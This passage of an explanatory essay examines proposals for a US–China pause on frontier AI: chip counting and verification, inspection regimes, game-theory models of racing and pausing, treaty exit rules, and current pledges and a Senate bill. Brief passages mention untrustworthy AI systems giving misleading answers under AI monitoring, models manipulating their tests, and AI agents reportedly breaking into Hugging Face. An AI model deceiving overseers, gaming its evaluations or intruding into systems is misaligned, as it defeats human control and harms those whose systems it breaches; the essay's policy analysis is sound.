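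The two plans disagree mostly about time. MIRI wants the option of a halt lasting decades because it thinks the safety problem is very hard. Plan A doesn't expect any deal between rivals to last that long, and Alexander points out that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. But in the comments on Plan A's announcement, a co-author said that the permanent pause was a serious proposal and might even be better than Plan A.

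### Counting chips

Under both plans, each government would need to confirm what the other's developers were doing rather than rely on trust, starting with a count of the chips. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) describes this kind of verification as one of the most important ways to reduce the risks of advanced AI.

Only a few companies, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories make them. Their records show who bought most of the existing stock. An agreement would have to add auditors in the factories and a register of serial numbers. It would also need rules for broken chips, which count as working under MIRI's draft until inspectors certify their destruction.

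Smuggling is the obvious way to keep chips out of the count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (units of computing power equal to one H100) reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in the country. If somebody could connect that many chips and use them as in the earlier example, a run at MIRI's upper limit would take less than half an hour.

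Plan A still expects the two governments to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. It assumes that China would want the agreement to work, whereas Beijing now has little reason to enforce American export controls. But China might hide some chips while helping to find the rest. New chips will soon outnumber the old ones, so the smuggled ones will make up a smaller share of the total. Scher and colleagues think the smaller share offers little reassurance, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips.

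### Locating them

Large data centres are hard to hide because they cover a lot of land and use a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. Outsiders can also learn a good deal from satellite images and permits, which Epoch AI uses to publish estimates of the power, cost and computing capacity of large AI data centres. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined one site in the United Arab Emirates and another in Memphis, Tennessee, and found that company announcements did not match what the images showed.

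Satellite images are better for finding data centers than for estimating how much computing power is inside them. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI lowered its estimate for one Huawei site from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to its *AI data centers updates*. An error of 8,000 is reasonable for a private researcher, but it would be enough to fill 500 clusters of the largest size that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored.

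Chips could also report their own location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method in which servers in known places send signals to a chip and time its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a very quick reply proves that the chip is close to the server. The chip signs each reply with a secret digital key. If the chip's owner extracted the key, another device near the server could answer for the chip while it was somewhere else.

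Today's chips are not secure enough against a government that wants to do this. Scher and colleagues estimated that developing secure versions would take two to five years, and fitting them to existing chips another year or two. They saw no significant progress in the year before they wrote. Until such chips exist, someone has to inspect in person.

### Inspecting data centres

Governments could begin physical inspections immediately. Inspectors would count the chips in a declared data centre and install cameras to check that none were removed. Scher and Thiergart argue that such access can often replace technology that nobody has built yet. Inspections would still require trained staff and a way to protect trade secrets, perhaps through managed access, which lets a host hide what is irrelevant to the treaty.

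Inspectors would need faster access than under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a host keep them outside a suspected site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country. In that time, about 2,600 H100s could complete a training run at MIRI's upper limit, and the developer could copy the finished model elsewhere. MIRI's draft asks governments to put their clusters within 12 hours of an international airport, but this only helps if the host lets inspectors in when they arrive.

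### Checking what the chips computed

Even a perfect count of the chips would not show what they had been used for. The simplest way to check is for a data centre to record what each chip did and for how long, and for auditors to confirm enough of the records to show that the remaining hours were too few for a forbidden run. The records would have to be very accurate, or the limit would need a large margin. If a site with 10,000 H100s could not account for 1 per cent of its chips' time over a month, the missing hours would be enough for about a quarter of a run at MIRI's upper limit, at the rate in the earlier example.

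Auditors would then have to confirm that the records were true. They could monitor each chip's electricity use, but a government could disguise a training run. Scher and Thiergart think limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips is more promising. Chips training a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust it, while chips answering customers mostly send text, which requires far less data. If inspectors allowed a group of 128 chips only a slow connection to the outside, it could still serve customers but could not contribute efficiently to a larger training run. Engineers could probably limit connections this way with small changes to existing equipment. Better distributed training methods that exchange less data would make this limit less effective.

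Another method lets auditors check the work itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching a device to every cable that carries data into or out of a data centre. The device turns the data into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the original. The auditors would keep the hashes, which don't reveal the content, and the operator would keep the data. Later the auditors could pick a hash and require the operator to produce the matching data inside a sealed facility, where computers would check that the data centre had done what it declared. The operator might still run something secret, but it would find it very hard to get the results out of the building.

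The auditors would not have to check everything. If a share f of the entries were false and they checked k of them at random, their chance of finding at least one false entry would be

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 1 per cent of the entries were false, 300 checks would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. A cheat could lower that chance by falsifying fewer entries, but this would make a large training run harder to hide.

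This calculation assumes that repeating a computation gives the same result, but with AI systems it often doesn't, because tiny differences in the order of calculations can change the result. A critic commenting on *A system overview*, which describes a related design, argues that exact repetition requires every program and component in a data centre to behave predictably, and that one update could stop the results from matching. The critic expects that requiring this across whole fleets of chips would slow most legitimate work. Auditors could accept approximate matches, but a cheat might then hide something in the difference.

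The hardware also has to be trustworthy. If China built the computers that repeat the calculations, the United States might suspect tampering, and China might suspect the same of American computers. Scher and Thiergart called a data centre that both sides trust "a tall order". *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes to avoid the problem by using simple devices for the sensitive steps and keeping them apart from the powerful chips that repeat the work. The results would be checked in rooms with no outside connection, so neither government would have to trust the other's chips.

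Estimates of when all this could be ready have become more optimistic. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought most methods needed years of research. A year later *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) said governments could check AI work in data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. Alexander, who has recommended grants to groups developing the technology, now says one to two years. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about Plan A, say the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and that it would add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre.

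The engineering is still at an early stage, however. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware firm Amodo, says that the firm is building a pilot system on a single rack of Nvidia chips and that a startup called Lucid Computing is testing similar methods on servers in a research cluster. According to *Fides*, an open-source project that summarises Amodo's own assessment, only four of the 17 strands of work needed were active, six had not started and seven were not on track. This account is second-hand, but it suggests that the forecast of one to two years depends on much more money and staff.

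### Finding hidden sites and forbidden research

A government that wanted to cheat would probably avoid the monitored data centres. Scher and Thiergart would rather follow chips from the factory than search for secret buildings, because distributed training could let many small sites replace a large one. Intelligence agencies could add information from electricity records, intercepted messages and informers. Under MIRI's draft, any party could request a challenge inspection, but the Executive Council would have to approve it. Because the council acts by consensus, China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter, since neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in its council's decision.

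Plan A accepts that some chips would stay hidden. It calculates that a secret project with the hidden 1.5 per cent would need more than ten years to build AI that could give its owner a decisive advantage. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* puts the median estimate for such a project at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than twice Epoch's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The commenter doubts that so much computing power would be harmless for more than ten years.

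Publication makes the problem worse because it gives secret projects new algorithms, though not more chips. Plan A tries to address this by slowing algorithmic progress and relying mostly on larger training runs, where the open projects have a big advantage. But if a researcher unexpectedly found a much more efficient method, the requirement to publish would make it available to every secret project.

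MIRI's draft would try to prevent that research. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it, so governments could interview many of them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in the training runs the treaty permits, since these would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. These measures might catch a large laboratory whose staff had doubts about the work, but they would be much less likely to catch a few loyal researchers secretly testing a good idea on a small cluster.

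In the comments on Plan A, one critic suggested that American and Chinese officials work inside each other's laboratories and keep dangerous discoveries secret. Another commenter pointed out that both governments would then know about any very efficient algorithm, and either could use it without the other finding out. The arrangement might keep the algorithm from everyone else, but it would not help the two countries trust each other. *Verification for International AI Governance* expects technical and political barriers to make some AI activities impossible to check, even if governments can monitor large data centres.

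### How a pause would end

Governments will be more willing to start a pause if they know how it could end. Finke compared eight treaties and treaty systems, covering nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate change and the ozone layer. None sets conditions for the parties to declare its goal met and end it. Their terms on ending deal mainly with expiry dates and early withdrawal.

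He then graded several ways to end or relax a limit on training compute. "Accuracy" is how well a condition tracks whether AI has become safer, and "freedom" is how much control each state keeps over its own decisions.

| Condition | Accuracy | Easy to verify | Freedom | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
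| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

These are one researcher's untested judgements, but they show the main difficulty, which is that the conditions that are easiest to write provide the least evidence of safety. A fixed date is simple, but AI would not necessarily be safer by then. If companies expected the pause to end on that date, they would spend the time preparing to restart, as naval designers did before the battleship limits lapsed in 1936. A period without accidents is also easy to check, but it would mostly show that the permitted models were safe, and someone who wanted the pause to continue could cause an accident on purpose.

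Someone would have to judge whether a condition based on progress in safety had been met. Finke considers a council of experts, which might estimate the chance that unrestricted AI would cause human extinction in the next 25 years. Governments could disagree with the estimate, or worry more about unemployment than extinction. The council could instead rule on narrower questions, such as whether researchers can prove that a system will not produce harmful output. MIRI's draft combines the two approaches, calling for both a consensus among experts and several years in which researchers have a good record of solving safety problems. It also suggests adding controls on misuse and a cautious international AI project.

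A single test result would be a poor condition for ending a pause. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. The developers then opened the challenge to the public, and within five days several people had succeeded on all ten. If a pause had depended on the first result, governments would have lifted it too soon.

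Plan A depends on safety evidence too, but much of it would come from AI systems, which would do most of the research during the pause on whether people could trust more advanced ones. An untrustworthy system might give misleading answers, so Plan A would keep these systems in guarded data centres, have AI from other companies and countries monitor them, and let human experts investigate anything suspicious. Alexander admits such controls would not hold a superintelligence, which is why the pause would have to come before anyone built one. The restart in 2040 is part of the story, not a deadline, and he thinks people should wait until 2100 if trustworthy AI systems said they needed that long.

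Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit, including protection against uncontrolled AI, serious misuse and social upheaval. If the parties had not accepted the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. He takes the idea partly from the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members first agreed to study the problem and left firm limits for later. He would reverse that order for AI, with the limits starting at once and the parties agreeing later on how to lift them.

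He would also let a state leave after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. This period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction so far took about four months, so a member that noticed the project immediately and gave notice the same day would be free to act by the time the data centre opened. Finke notes that 28 per cent of the notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements were four months or shorter.

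Finke's four-month notice period may be short enough to let members deal with an outsider, but it would give them little protection against a member that left. A departing state would already have its chips and data centres, so it could prepare a large training run during the notice period and start it as soon as the period ended. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice and lets the other members use that time, with the departing state's cooperation, to make sure it cannot build superintelligence. This offers more protection than Finke's rule if the departing state obeys it, but it is harder to obey, and a state that was leaving because it felt threatened would have strong reasons to refuse.

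The proposals also differ in what happens if the United States and China cannot agree. Finke's agreement would end after five years unless both countries extended it, so either could end the pause by refusing. Under MIRI's draft, the limits would stay in place until both agreed to raise them, and a state that objected could only give notice and leave. The country that was behind when the pause began would have more reason to accept a short agreement, because it could expect to resume the race within a few years.

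## When rivals would gain by joining and keeping a pause

A government will join a pause only if it expects to do better inside the agreement than outside, and it will stay only if complying looks better than cheating. Critics of an AI pause usually say that no government could expect to do better inside. They argue that if either the United States or China stops, the other does best to continue and win, so each races whatever the other does, even if both would prefer that neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Whether two countries are in one depends on how bad they think a catastrophe would be and how much they value winning.

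### Two states that can race or pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing. A state that builds it first and safely gets 1, and the other gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W = 1, the winner takes everything. In a catastrophe, each state loses C. A state that races is more likely to finish first, but if it does, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. There is no such risk if a pausing state finishes first. In this model a pause slows a state down without taking it out of the contest, so one state eventually wins safely even if both pause.

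The table below applies their formulas to two equally capable states when the winner takes everything. A state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent, and its expected payoff is then 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C), which is 0.57 if C = 1.

| This state | Its rival | Payoff to this state if C = 1 | Payoff to this state if C = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.50 | 0.50 |
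| Races | Pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Pauses | Races | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| Races | Races | 0.28 | −0.03 |

If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good (C = 1), each state does better to race whatever its rival does. Once C reaches about 1.6, a state does better to pause if its rival pauses, but still does better to race if its rival races. Both then want a pause, provided each can count on the other to pause. Above about 8.9, each state would pause even if its rival raced.

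The value of winning matters as much. If the loser kept 30 per cent of the prize (W = 0.7), a mutual pause would become attractive at C = 0.8 instead of 1.6. A credible promise to share the benefits of superintelligence might therefore encourage a pause as much as a warning about extinction would.

A pause is harder to agree on when the states are unequal. Suppose one state, the leader, would win 95 per cent of the time if both followed the same policy. It would pause whatever its rival did, because it would probably win anyway. The other state, the follower, would keep racing against a paused leader unless C exceeded about 3.9, since cutting corners is its only real chance of winning. But in the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, a follower that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology until it has caught up.

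The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent risk loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Their result also depends on the assumption that a state that pauses and then wins will build superintelligence safely.

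*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. If a catastrophe would hurt every country equally, a state suffers the same harm whoever deploys first, so the harm cancels out when the state compares moving with waiting, and a bigger catastrophe deters nobody. The two models differ on what restraint achieves. A worse catastrophe is a reason to pause if a state's own pause makes it less likely. But if the state expects its rival to build the dangerous system regardless, pausing gives up the advantage of deploying first and prevents very little. An agreement that both sides believe in could change that expectation, which is why it matters so much whether each side can verify the other's compliance.

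*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that can speed up or slow down AI development at any time. Racing is the only stable outcome when the risk of disaster is low. When the risk is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leading firm instead runs ahead to a chosen point and then waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. At intermediate risk, either pattern can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Faster safety research makes restraint easier, but a race is still possible even if safety research almost keeps pace with AI. A disaster in this model only ends the firms' profits, though Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

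### How much detection is enough

Suppose that both states join a pause. Let G be what a state would gain, compared with complying, from a breakout that nobody detects. Let L be what it would lose, compared with complying, if the other side detected the breakout, and let q be the chance of detection. Cheating does not pay when the expected loss is at least as large as the expected gain:

q × L ≥ (1 − q) × G, which is the same as q ≥ G / (G + L)

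If, for illustration, G is 30 and L is 10, the chance of detection has to be at least 30 / 40, or 0.75. A chance of 0.5 would be enough if the loss rose to 30, and 0.25 if it rose to 90. Governments that can't inspect well can therefore compensate by responding more harshly to a breakout or by making one less valuable.

A cheating country's loss depends on what the other side does after catching it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that the United States is usually "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The INF Treaty fits this pattern, since the United States publicly accused Russia of a violation more than four years before giving notice that it would withdraw.

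Let r be the chance that detection leads to an effective response, and suppose that without one the cheat keeps its gain. The condition becomes

q × r ≥ G / (G + L)

With the same invented numbers and r = 0.8, inspectors would have to catch about 94 per cent of breakouts. If r fell below 0.75, even certain detection would not deter cheating. A government that spent heavily on inspectors but never decided how to act on their findings might get little deterrence for its money.

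Detection also has to come early enough for the other side to act on it. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms that face a high risk of disaster would stop if and only if their rivals stopped. When they cannot see each other clearly, they end up in a war of attrition, where each side holds out hoping the other will give up first.

### Why governments refuse inspections

Rivals would save a great deal by limiting weapons together, since military spending took about 2.2 per cent of world output in 2016, yet they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that a government could let inspectors see enough to remove its rivals' fear of cheating, but often refuses because the inspectors would also learn things that could help an enemy defeat it.

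An agreement that relies on inspections must therefore give inspectors enough access to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that their government would rather exploit what it learned than keep the agreement. No agreement is possible if one side needs more access to be reassured than the other can safely give. Without this conflict, Coe and Vaynman's model always allows a deal, however tempting it is to cheat, because the inspected side can keep granting access until its rival is satisfied.

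Coe and Vaynman's clearest example is Iraq. It had suspended its programmes to make weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because its leaders believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured other governments, and Coe and Vaynman think this contributed to the 2003 war.

Between the world wars, France insisted that any general arms agreement include inspections, to make sure that Germany stayed weaker. Britain resisted because it feared inspectors would discover how weak its own forces were. The great powers could still limit battleships because spies could count them. In the talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections once they thought the danger to their secrets was less severe.

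The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This figure reflects the importance of the cases, but it does not measure how much of that spending an agreement would have prevented if secrecy had not been a problem. Gorbachev's rise to power also helps to explain why Moscow accepted inspections in 1987, so secrecy is only part of the explanation.

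According to Coe and Vaynman, inspections have to be more intrusive when a forbidden activity is small, quick, possible at many sites or hard to tell from civilian work, and they are more dangerous when the inspected site holds other secrets. The size of large data centres and their fairly small number should allow less intrusive inspections. In the United States, private companies own most of these centres, and journalists report on the industry. But the same chips serve both civilian and military users. Vaynman and Volpe point out in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that governments want to limit military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses of the same technology.

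The secrets in a data centre are also unusually valuable. An inspector who copied a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would give the rival the model. Leaked training methods would help the rival build the next model, and details of the power supply and cooling would help it plan sabotage. American companies have more to lose from leaked methods because they are ahead. China may worry more about exposing military and political secrets because its government controls much more information. Each government might therefore propose inspections that it could tolerate but the other could not.

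A complete halt would increase the reward for cheating, because a secret training run would be worth most when everyone else had stopped. Coe and Vaynman note that an agreement limiting a technically skilled state to 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one limiting it to zero, because a few secret weapons matter more when there are no others. However, a zero limit is easier to check, as the American missile negotiators found.

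If the devices that record hashes of a data centre's traffic worked, governments could get the same reassurance while exposing fewer secrets. But the devices would not cover chips at undeclared sites, where inspectors would still have to look inside buildings the host wanted to keep closed.

### How the response window shrinks

A pause can become harder to keep even if nobody cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a hypothetical case in which two countries stop improving their AI while their stocks of chips continue to grow. The visible gap between them stays the same, but every month each could carry out a secret breakout faster, leaving the other less time to respond.

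The follower starts six months behind the leader. It progresses through its own research and through diffusion, Gan's term for learning from the leader's research. Diffusion supplies 81 per cent of its progress at first, but the follower has less left to learn as it gets closer, so it would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Gan takes the lag and the catch-up time from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and assumes that compute doubles every six months.

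Each country in the example gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that breaks out successfully gets 3.2. Its gain from undetected cheating is 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7, and its loss if caught in time is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5, because the other country restarts and they race. The formula above then gives

0.7 / (0.7 + 1.5) ≈ 0.32

Inspectors would therefore need to catch a breakout only about a third of the time, much less often than in the invented example. But a country that tried anyway would succeed in 68 per cent of cases, and a government that thought its survival was at stake would probably want a higher detection rate.

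Inspectors also have to catch the breakout before the window closes. If they would discover it at an average rate of m times a month, their chance of doing so within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For this to reach 32 per cent, m × w has to be at least 0.383, so halving the window doubles the monitoring needed. Monitoring costs each country 27 × m in the example, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. The most monitoring they will accept is therefore 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056 findings a month. The shortest window that this much monitoring can protect is

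0.383 ÷ 0.0556 ≈ 6.9 months

| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Payoff from cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

Racing would give each country a payoff of 1.0, so by month 24 both would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. The example last supports cooperation at month 18.9, when the window has fallen to 6.9 months. Changing one assumption at a time moves that date substantially.

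| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs a month to restart | 14.8 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has more compute and relies on diffusion for 61 per cent of its initial progress | 8.0 |
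| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never possible |

The period the model covers ends at 31.8 months. After that, the planned 36-month pause would expire before a breakout could succeed. Matching safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer and therefore worth more to both countries.

A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, even if its models were still six months behind. Close rivals could still start a pause if monitoring cost half as much. Export controls on chips might therefore make a pause easier to keep by holding China back, but they could also make China less willing to join one. When Gan raises the leader's expected share of control after a race from 50 to 55 per cent, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the last workable date moves forward to month 10.8.

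Fear of catastrophe helps sustain a pause only up to a point. In Gan's scenario, a race that started at the beginning of the pause would carry an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe. The leader would rather let the follower break out of the pause than join such a race. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. After about six months, safety research would lower the risk enough to make the leader's threat to restart believable, and cooperation would be possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the initial risk were much lower, cooperation would be possible only at the very start, because after that neither country would gain enough to make monitoring worthwhile.

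These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. In the model, inspectors never raise false alarms, and a country that breaks out cannot reverse that decision. The follower always has 12 months to detect and respond to a breakout by the leader, however long the pause has lasted. If the leader's breakout also became faster as chips accumulated, cooperation could end at month 12.4.

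The model also assumes that being overtaken is decisive. In Gan's simulation, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would lose its lead to a cheating follower but would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower's breakout would then matter only if it could use its temporary lead, for example to attack. The benefits of a pause are also uncertain, because they depend on whether the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. If it can, a two-year mutual pause cuts the simulated risk of catastrophe from 80 to 7 per cent. If it cannot, the pause cuts the risk only from 99 to 79 per cent.

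The direction of the result is more believable than the dates. If chips keep accumulating, each side will have less time to answer a breakout, and monitoring that was adequate at the start may become inadequate. Plan A's pause would last five years, more than three times as long as Gan's main example supports. An agreement of that length would need monitoring that uses fewer resources, or limits on new chips as well as on training. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, so the secrets it exposes would be a further drawback.

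### What rivals know about each other

Governments entering a pause may not know how far ahead or behind they are. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states that can trade some safety for speed. It compares states that know neither side's capabilities, states that know only their own, and states that know both. In the model, knowing neither side's capabilities is never more dangerous than knowing only one's own.

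Learning how close a rival is can make the race safer or more dangerous. States that discover a wide gap compete less, because the follower is unlikely to catch up and the leader knows it, but states cut corners on safety when they discover they are close. Which effect is larger depends on how decisive a small lead is. Openness makes the race safer on average if luck still plays a large part in who wins, but more dangerous if even a slight lead almost guarantees victory and the two states are very hostile.

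Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile and space races. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The Soviet satellite Sputnik, launched in October 1957, was a real and public achievement. The Americans turned out to be close behind and launched a satellite within four months. These cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, so the cases cannot show how often openness has this effect.

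The timing of disclosure may matter for an AI pause. Once limits are in force, openness helps each side notice if the other breaks them. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Before any limits exist, the same openness might set off a race if two governments learn that they are almost level. MIRI suggests that the United States and China notify each other of large training runs before negotiating limits, and this order carries some of that risk. Agreeing on at least a temporary limit first would reduce it.

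### Whether a warning event would help

Some supporters of a pause expect an accident to persuade governments when arguments have failed. In the payoff table, the prisoner's dilemma would end if an event convinced both states that the harm from a catastrophe would be three times the value of winning, instead of equal to it. The two governments would still have to trust or check each other, but each would want the pause to succeed. The Cuban missile crisis seems to have had a similar effect on the nuclear test talks.

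Roussel and colleagues think that perceptions of the danger are already moving in this direction. They cite a March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause and gathered more than 30,000 signatures, and a poll that year in which 61 per cent of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity. That November, 28 countries signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that raised concerns about catastrophic risks. This is good evidence that more people are worried, but weaker evidence that governments would accept a halt, because they give up very little by signing a declaration or setting up a safety institute. President Trump's opposition to international regulation suggests that the change in perceptions has not reached the US government, whose position matters most.

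The main objection is that a frightening event may also show how powerful the technology is. Sputnik alarmed Americans, and their government responded by speeding up. The same could happen after an AI disaster if each government concluded that it would be safe only if it controlled such systems first. Roussel and colleagues' formulas can illustrate this with invented values. Suppose two equal states start with C = 1 and W = 0.7, at which each would join a mutual pause. An event then raises C to 1.5 but also persuades them that the winner would take everything (W = 1). A pause is now attractive only if C is at least about 1.6, so both states would race even though they had become more afraid.

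The lesson people draw from the event would therefore matter as much as how badly it scared them. An accident in which a developer lost control of its own system would be more likely to encourage restraint than a successful attack by a rival. Even then, both governments would have to see the accident as a reason for restraint. If only one did, it might pause alone and improve the other's chance of winning.

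A sufficiently serious accident might also come too late for a pause to help. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes that governments agree on warning signs in advance. These include rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself and increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests. When the signs appeared, developers would slow or stop specified work before anyone built a dangerous system. Wagman wrote after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, an incident she thinks made the industry's safety concerns harder to dismiss.

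If governments agreed in advance on a threshold for pausing, they could bargain before they knew which of them a halt would hurt most. But developers would produce much of the evidence about whether it had been crossed, and the country in the lead when a warning sign appeared would have a strong reason to dispute it. The agreement would need a third party with enough access to judge whether the threshold had been crossed and enough authority for both governments to accept its decision.

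## What governments and companies have committed to so far

No government has given an outside body that kind of access or authority. By early December 2026, AI companies had paused some of their own training and signed a voluntary accord with the White House, while the United States and China had agreed to hold talks and warn each other of accidents. None of these commitments limits how capable a model may become. Diplomats have spent the most time on a much narrower ban, one on weapons that choose and attack targets without human control, but they still have no treaty.

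### Calls for a ban or a slowdown

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported building it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, who worked for Presidents Obama and Biden, also signed.

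The statement leaves so much open that people who disagree about almost everything else could sign it. It doesn't specify which governments should act, how to recognise superintelligence or who would judge the scientific consensus. Most signatories also have no AI systems to give up. The statement lacks any sign of a serious offer, such as a detailed draft or a willingness to accept inspection, but it shows politicians that a ban has supporters on both sides.

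Executives whose companies do have such systems have asked for less. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, for companies to coordinate how fast they advance, and for governments to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators whatever its rivals did, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. These promises are the closest that anyone making such calls has come to accepting inspection themselves. The essay's other proposals don't commit Anthropic to anything until others agree.

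Around the start of December, Amodei, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were still saying the industry needed to slow down, according to UA.News' *US Senator Sanders calls AI an emergency*. OpenAI has described limits that would rise gradually as safety techniques improve, similar to the rising ceiling in Plan A (TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*). On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. VOA quotes him urging researchers to leave the "default path", but this does not amount to proposing a limit on Meta's own models.

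These executives could lose a lot of money in a slowdown, so their warnings deserve more weight than a signature from someone with nothing at stake. But they also run leading companies, and a slowdown that applied to everyone would protect their lead, as Churchill's proposed naval holiday would have protected Britain's. They could reduce suspicion about their motives by saying that they would still support a slowdown that let their rivals catch up.

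### The bill to ban superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is much more detailed. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced it on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the House version the next day. Ansari was one of the original sponsors.

*Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (The Standard, 2026) describes a bill that would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause work on advanced systems until the department was fully staffed and had set safety rules. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. The bill would also ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities in most fields or can destroy or disempower humanity. Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for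 up to 20 years.

The pause would generally cover any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, which is ten times the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit training. On the earlier assumptions about Nvidia's H100 chips, a data centre with 10,000 of them would reach the bill's threshold in less than two weeks:

10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 1.01 × 10⁶ seconds, or 11.7 days

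GPT-4 was already above this threshold in 2023, so the pause would affect every leading American developer. The head of the new department would adjust the threshold each year, which would help with the problem of better algorithms if the adjustments kept up with them.

The condition for ending the pause is easy to check but has little to do with whether AI has become safer. A president who disliked regulation could fill the posts quickly and approve weak rules, and one who wanted the pause to continue could leave some posts empty.

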